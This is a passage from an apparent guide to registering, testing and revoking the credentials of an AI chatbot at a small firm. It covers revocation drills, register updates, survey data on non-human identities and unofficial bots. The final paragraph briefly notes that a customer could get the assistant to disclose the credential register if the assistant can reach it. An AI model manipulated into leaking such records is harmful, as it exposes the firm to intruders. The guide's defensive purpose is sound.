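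Some rows need a different test. The developer can test the Slack signing secret by signing a harmless request and checking that the program accepts it, and the webhook by sending a labelled test message through it. For the model and tool credentials, he should look for a query that returns the account's name and permissions. If there isn't one, a small read request at least shows that the credential works.

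These queries don't establish effective authority, so the developer should also try a few actions that ought to fail. For example, he could try to delete a ticket with the assistant's token, using a dummy ticket in case the deletion succeeds.

### Rehearsing a revocation

A revocation owner with the right access may still be unable to use it quickly, for example because they forgot a password or left a two-factor device at home. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends practising revocation and measuring how long it takes. It warns that a discussion exercise isn't enough unless the team can revoke the credential.

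A rehearsal shouldn't interrupt the real bot, so the developer needs a separate test app on each platform. On Slack, he should create it in a spare workspace, because an app that isn't publicly distributed, like Larkfield's, can only be installed in the workspace that owns it. On Discord, he needs a separate app even if he tests in a spare server, because resetting the real bot's token would disconnect it everywhere.

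The test can then follow the same steps as a real emergency:

1. Someone raises the alarm without warning the revocation owner and notes the time.
2. The revocation owner revokes the test token, using only the register and their own accounts.
3. A colleague sends a harmless query with the old token every five seconds until it fails.
4. The developer gives the program a new token and confirms that the bot answers again.

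Suppose the alarm goes out at 10:00, the developer resets the token at 10:19, and the old token fails by 10:19:05. The bot answers again at 10:31. In the exposure sum, *C* is 19 minutes and *R* is no more than five seconds. The interruption lasts 12 minutes. If the developer spent most of the 19 minutes trying to sign in, a faster platform wouldn't have helped. The firm should repeat the test with the deputy, without the owner's help.

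Slack's test mode for `auth.revoke` lets a developer check the call without revoking the token, so it can't show what would break if the token were revoked. The `revoked` field in the response shows whether Slack actually revoked it.

A real revocation in the spare workspace can also show what else stops working. According to Slack's page for the method, the app stays installed, but according to the OAuth guide, Slack removes the webhooks associated with the bot token, and the app appears to be uninstalled if it has no user tokens. The developer should note what happens to the test bot's webhooks and slash commands as well as its channels.

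### When to update the register

A row can become wrong in an afternoon, so the firm should update the register whenever one of these events occurs:

- **A new scope or permission.** The approver should check the row's effective authority first. Slack suggests sorting scopes into those that developers may always use, those that need approval and those that are normally forbidden. Its examples are `chat:write`, `channels:history` and `admin`.
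- **A new space.** The credential's reach has grown, and the new space has administrators who need to know how to remove the bot.
- **A departure or change of job.** Someone should search the whole register for the person's name. A developer may appear as an issuer, a revocation owner and a deputy, and may also have copies on a laptop.
- **A change of vendor.** The firm should revoke the old vendor's credentials once the new service works. It should also ask the old vendor to delete its copies, including those in backups.

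Replacing a credential also changes its reference and test date. A small script could run the identity queries every night and report any difference from the register. It could use the tokens already on the host, so the firm wouldn't need to create another credential.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends registering each credential when someone creates it. At Larkfield, the developer could add a row to the inventory before putting a new token on the server. That would take a few minutes, but a search like the one that found the old webhook might take a day.

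### What organisations say about their records

The best available figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026), which draws on 383 survey responses from IT and security professionals in August and September 2025. The term *non-human identities* covers service accounts and the keys and tokens that programs use. Oasis Security, which sells software for managing these identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, according to the Alliance. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

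More than 16 per cent of organisations said they didn't track the creation of new AI-related identities. Twenty-four per cent took more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak, and 30 per cent took more than a day to assess a serious one. SC Media's *Firms lack confidence securing non-human identities* also reports that 78 per cent had no documented policies for managing AI identities, and 51 per cent named unclear ownership and excessive access as major problems.

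The low figure for tracking may still be too optimistic. An organisation that records each new token may not know who should revoke it, and respondents can't report credentials they don't know about. But the survey's sponsor benefits if the problem looks serious, so the figure could also be too low. The respondents were IT and security staff, so the results probably reveal little about firms like Larkfield, where an office manager looks after Slack.

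Official guidance is broadly consistent with the register. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends using key-management guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, as a model for planning how to create, protect and replace a credential, and how to recover if it leaks. NIST wrote that guidance for cryptographic keys, so it doesn't settle who should be responsible for an AI agent. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security risks, ranked improper offboarding first in its 2025 list for non-human identities. Larkfield's Telegram bot, which is still in a former contractor's name, is a good example of that risk.

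### Bots and accounts the search can miss

An unofficial bot may have no app registration. Some people automate ordinary Discord accounts, which Discord forbids, and these accounts look like any other member to a server's administrators. An assistant linked to an employee's WhatsApp appears only on that employee's Linked devices screen. Even Microsoft's agent registry can't list a bot that runs through an account outside the company.

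Personal accounts cause a similar problem with approved apps. Slack warns that an employee could sign in to an outside service with a personal account and connect the company's Slack data to it, which would put the data in an account the company doesn't manage. Slack advises app developers to check that the person's account matches the company's domain, but the customer can't be sure that every developer does.

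Asking staff may be the best way to find these bots. Larkfield could give them a month to report any assistant they have connected to their work, and promise not to punish anyone who reports one. People who expect to lose a useful tool will keep quiet, so the firm should offer an approved alternative where it can.

The finished register contains no secrets, but it would also help an intruder because it shows which credentials grant the widest access, where to find them and which have no deputy. Larkfield should keep it off the assistant's server and out of any folder the assistant can search, since a customer might otherwise get the assistant to disclose it. Only the people who maintain the register or revoke credentials need the full version. Everyone else needs a single printed page with the bot's name, instructions for removing it from each space and two telephone numbers.
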